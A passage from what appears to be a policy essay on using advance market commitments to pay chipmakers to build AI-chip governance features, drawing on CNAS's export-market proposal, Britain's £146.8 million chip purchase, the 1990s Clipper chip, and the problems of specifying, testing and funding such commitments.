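The last row of the table returns to the chipmaker's fear that a working mechanism will lead to a mandate. It uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which a mandate costs the firm $2 billion and being ready for one is worth $400 million. If preparing raises the chance of a mandate from 20% to 30%, the firm expects to lose $200 million from the added risk and gain $120 million from being ready. The premium has to cover the $80 million difference and the cost of the redesign. A large enough commitment can do this, unlike a grant, because the chipmaker keeps the profit.

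### CNAS and export markets

CNAS proposed in January 2024 that the US Commerce Department use "advance export market commitments" to get American chip designers to develop governance features. The government would promise companies access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their controlled products. It would not commit to buying any chips itself, and foreign customers would pay for them. The reward might be a promise not to extend export controls to more countries, easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China, or controls aimed at particular users instead of whole countries. CNAS thought this would work without public money because export restrictions had cost the companies so much revenue.

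The Commerce Department would decide what qualified. It would work with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security to study the attacks to expect in each export setting and list the features needed to counter them. CNAS expected the requirements to become stricter in stages. Chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling could start with a firmware licence. Later chips would show whether someone had tampered with them, which would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. The most secure chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. Companies could therefore earn money before the technology was finished, which a single prize for the final product would not allow.

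The proposal guarantees less than a purchase would, both in quantity and in legal force. Officials can promise to approve exports, but they can't promise that foreign companies will order anything, and the Chinese government can tell its companies not to. In 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual kinds of court review, so a company that spent $100 million and then lost its promised market on national security grounds would have little recourse. A sensible company would put a low value on π from the start.

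The Commerce Department does not appear to have made any such commitment. Burga's plan for certified chips developed the idea further, but it also remained a proposal. The Trump administration has since granted something close to one of CNAS's proposed rewards, easier licensing for Nvidia's H200 in China, in return for a fee.

### Britain's commitment

Britain has gone further than any other country in committing to buy AI chips in advance, though for reasons of industrial policy. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a November 2025 letter from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), to a House of Lords committee, sets out a plan for the government to act as a "first customer" for British AI hardware companies. Subject to due diligence, the government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once the companies had reached a performance benchmark.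 *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025) reports that the government modelled the promise on its purchases of Covid vaccines and meant it for inference chips, which run trained AI models.

The UK government wanted to keep chip companies in the country. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* links the policy to the loss of Graphcore to the Japanese investor SoftBank and Alphawave to the American chipmaker Qualcomm. A written statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, describes the intended suppliers as promising start-ups that were struggling to get started without investment. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, found it interesting that the government would buy chips rather than only give grants.

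In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million and planned to spend a further £250 million on specialised chips as the technology matured. It intended to award the £150 million that summer but did not announce the winners until 6 December. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Lumai will supply its Iris servers. DSIT expects the first phase of the supercomputer, including the hardware from these contracts, to start operating in early 2028.

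#### What the chips had to do

The government's public descriptions of the test all concern performance. Narayan's letter refers to a high-performance benchmark, and a minister used almost the same words in a March debate (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026). The UK government's June press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, gives the most specific description. It defines an advance market commitment as binding and based on technical specifications agreed beforehand, and limits this one to companies whose hardware "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". None of these descriptions mentions location verification, metering, tamper resistance or any other governance feature.

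The contracts may well contain ordinary security terms. In a written answer published by the UK Parliament (2026), a minister said that the government bases procurement decisions on value for money, security and performance, not on a supplier's nationality. Raconteur, a business magazine, noted that the June plan did not require the chips to come from companies based in Britain. But there is no public sign that security decided who won, or that any of the three companies has to let an outsider check how its chips are used by their owner. The Cabinet Office lists the chip contracts and the new Secure Hardware Lab as separate items, which fits the plan's general pattern of funding speed and security research from separate budgets.

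The scheme also differs from the vaccine commitment in two ways that matter to anyone copying it. The vaccine fund stayed open to later entrants, and India's Serum Institute joined ten years after GSK and Pfizer. Britain chose three companies and committed nearly all the money to them, so a better chip in 2027 would have to compete for the next £250 million. The government has also invested in two of the winners through its Sovereign AI fund, which joined a funding round for OLIX announced in August and invested in Fractile in November, alongside the British Business Bank. These stakes make the government less likely to cheat the two companies, but they also make it a poor judge of whether the companies' products have passed.

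Even the requirement that a chip "outperforms the state of the art" needs careful drafting. Nvidia will have released faster chips by early 2028, and a start-up that beats the best GPU of 2026 may not beat those. The start-up needs to know which year's chips it has to beat, on which models, and whether the comparison is per chip, per watt or per pound. Officials can specify these terms because engineers already know how to measure speed.

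#### What a governance feature might have added

The £146.8 million is worth about $195 million, enough to buy 6,500 chips at $30,000 each. Spreading a $100 million redesign over 6,500 chips, with the same 80% chance of payment, would require a premium of about $19,300 per chip. Britain's order is therefore far too small to cover an established chipmaker's cost of altering its main product.

A start-up that hasn't finished its chip has less to redo. If adding a signed identity and a location check cost it $10 million, which is a guess, the premium would be about $2,000 a chip. The total would be about $13 million, or £10 million, which is about 7% of what the government is spending. Young companies trying to beat Nvidia on speed might not want the distraction, however much they were paid. But features cost least to add before tape-out, and the government could ask for them when it writes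 the terms for the next £250 million.

### The Clipper phones

In the 1990s the US government tried to create a market for a security feature that most customers did not want. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it and persuaded AT&T to replace its encryption with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to let the government listen in with legal authorisation. The White House announced the plan in April 1993.

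The chip worked as follows:

- Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held half of a copy.
- At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key for encrypting the conversation.
- Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the temporary key, locked with the chip's own secret key.
- Investigators with authorisation could obtain both halves of the secret key, unlock the temporary key and decrypt the call.

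The Justice Department bought about 9,000 of the AT&T devices, reportedly for around $8 million, or nearly $900 each. It used money from confiscated assets, so it didn't have to ask Congress for a special appropriation. The government hoped that a large first order would lower the price and that companies dealing with it would buy compatible devices, though the standard was voluntary for everyone outside government.

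Few private buyers followed, and the project had ended by about 1996. Anyone who wanted private calls had reason to prefer encryption that the government held no key to, and such products were available, some of them free. Foreign customers had even less reason to trust a key held by the American government. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't check it. The device was also less attractive because it encrypted a call only if the person at the other end had one too.

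The feature did not reliably control the owner either. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could send a false data block in place of the real one. The receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit code, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze estimated that a computer trying random blocks would find one that passed in less than an hour. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that investigators couldn't decrypt with the stored keys.

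The government's order met the participation condition, since the premium was high enough for AT&T to make the product and have no reason to regret it. But the government's 9,000 purchases gave nobody else a reason to want one. A commitment to buy governed chips could fail in the same way if it paid for the redesign but left private customers free to choose an ordinary version.

The comparison with Clipper fits some mechanisms better than others. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what the customer is computing, and buyers of Nvidia's GPUs have fewer good alternatives than buyers of telephone encryption had. Offline licensing and flexHEG are much closer to Clipper, because someone other than the owner holds a key with power over the machine. Publishing the design and sharing the keys among several countries, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would meet two of the objections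 that led to Clipper's failure, but it would not make the restriction attractive to the chip's owner.

### Specifying something nobody has built

Vaccine donors could name the strains to cover, and British officials could name a benchmark. The requirements for a tamper-resistant enclosure are much harder to specify because they depend on attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The buyer could specify a test instead of a design. It could send sealed units to three independent laboratories and give each of them $500,000 and 90 days. The enclosure would pass if no laboratory extracted the key without leaving a visible trace. If each laboratory independently had an even chance of finding a serious flaw, a flawed enclosure would pass one time in eight. Ten laboratories would reduce this to about one in a thousand for $5 million, which is small next to a $130 million fund. In practice, the laboratories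 would share many methods and miss some of the same flaws, so the true risk would be higher.

A supplier will worry about the opposite error. If the buyer may tighten the specification whenever a new attack appears, the supplier can't know what it has to build, and π falls. Kremer's 2005 working group dealt with this for vaccines by letting an independent committee relax the standard but not raise it. For chips, that rule would sometimes oblige the government to pay for an enclosure that someone with few resources had recently learned to open. As a compromise, the government could pay most of the premium when the product passes and the rest two years later if nobody has demonstrated a practical attack. The supplier would then have a reason to keep fixing flaws, though it would ask for a higher premium.

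Even the test would be premature for flexHEG. A buyer could set a limit on lost speed and require the processor to reject unauthorised updates. But flexHEG is mainly meant to enforce rules that its overseers haven't written yet, and no finite test can establish that it will. A commitment made now would either be so vague that the buyer could refuse almost anything or so detailed that it required the wrong design.

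Small companies also have to survive until the money arrives. Project BioShield, a US programme begun in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Under the programme, the government promised VaxGen, a Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, payable on delivery. It cancelled the contract in December 2006 after VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. Payment on delivery protected taxpayers, but the country did not get the vaccine, and other small companies learned how risky such a contract could be.

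Frontier, a fund that Stripe, Alphabet and other companies launched in 2022 with $925 million to buy carbon removal, makes two kinds of purchase. It pays young suppliers in advance for small amounts, knowing that some will fail, and it offers suppliers with working technology larger contracts that pay on delivery. The same sequence would suit chip governance. Grants and prizes could fund the development of an enclosure up to a tested prototype, and a buyer could then write the specification from what the testers had learned.

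### A seller with a full order book

A guaranteed customer is worth a lot to a company that has none. Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill for much of the AI boom, so the only part of the commitment that matters to it is the price premium.

Delay might cost Nvidia more than the redesign itself. On revenue of $200 billion a year, one week's sales are about $3.8 billion. If the extra design work delayed a new chip by a week, most customers would wait, but if 5% of that week's sales went permanently to competitors, Nvidia would lose about $190 million in revenue. The lost profit alone could exceed the $100 million assumed for the redesign. Engineers who understand both chip security and Nvidia's designs are also scarce, and the company may prefer that they work on its next product rather than on a feature for one buyer.

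A commitment is more likely to attract AMD or a start-up than Nvidia. A signed government contract brings a young company revenue and helps it persuade investors. Britain's chosen suppliers, Fractile and OLIX, were not desperate for money, but neither had a customer base comparable to Nvidia's. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026, and by June the two companies had together raised more than £320 million. A working mechanism in a challenger's chip would also put Nvidia under the competitive pressure that Puller's model describes, though it would do little directly about the Nvidia chips that smugglers want.

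A funder who needs Nvidia's participation could offer the top-up on every governed chip the company sells, to any customer. If the offer covered 5 million chips, each chip's share of the redesign cost would fall to $25. With the extra $100 of manufacturing cost, the premium would need to be only $125 a chip, but the fund would have to hold $625 million. If the mechanism were a firmware feature that added $1 a chip instead of $100, $130 million would be enough. Broad top-ups therefore suit cheap features, while a fund could afford to support expensive hardware only in limited numbers.

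### Promises that outlast a government

After an election, a new government can drop its predecessor's commitment to buy a product before the product is ready. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said that the previous government had not set aside the money. In June 2025 they revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. A chip company that had hired engineers because of the first announcement would have had to pay them for ten months without a customer.

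A signed contract is much safer than an announcement. In the 1980s, American regulators promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment to persuade them to take over failing ones, but Congress later outlawed that treatment. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had to compensate the banks for breaking its contracts. The decision came seven years after the change, and some banks were still arguing over damages years later.

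An advance commitment also needs secure funding. US agencies generally can't commit funds that Congress hasn't appropriated, so the Commerce Department could not simply promise $130 million for 2030. BioShield avoided this problem because Congress provided the money in advance. The vaccine donors went further and signed binding agreements with the World Bank, which agreed to pay on schedule even if a donor was late. A philanthropist could give a chipmaker similar confidence by placing the money in trust, but $130 million is more than thirty times the 2024 flexHEG round.

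With the original figures, raising the chance of payment from 80% to 100% reduces the required fund from $130 million to $105 million. The saving would be smaller in practice because no legal arrangement can remove the technical risk. If chipmakers see only a 40% chance of payment because they think the next administration probably won't honor the commitment, the buyer has to promise $255 million for the same chips, and the larger promise gives that administration a stronger reason to break it.
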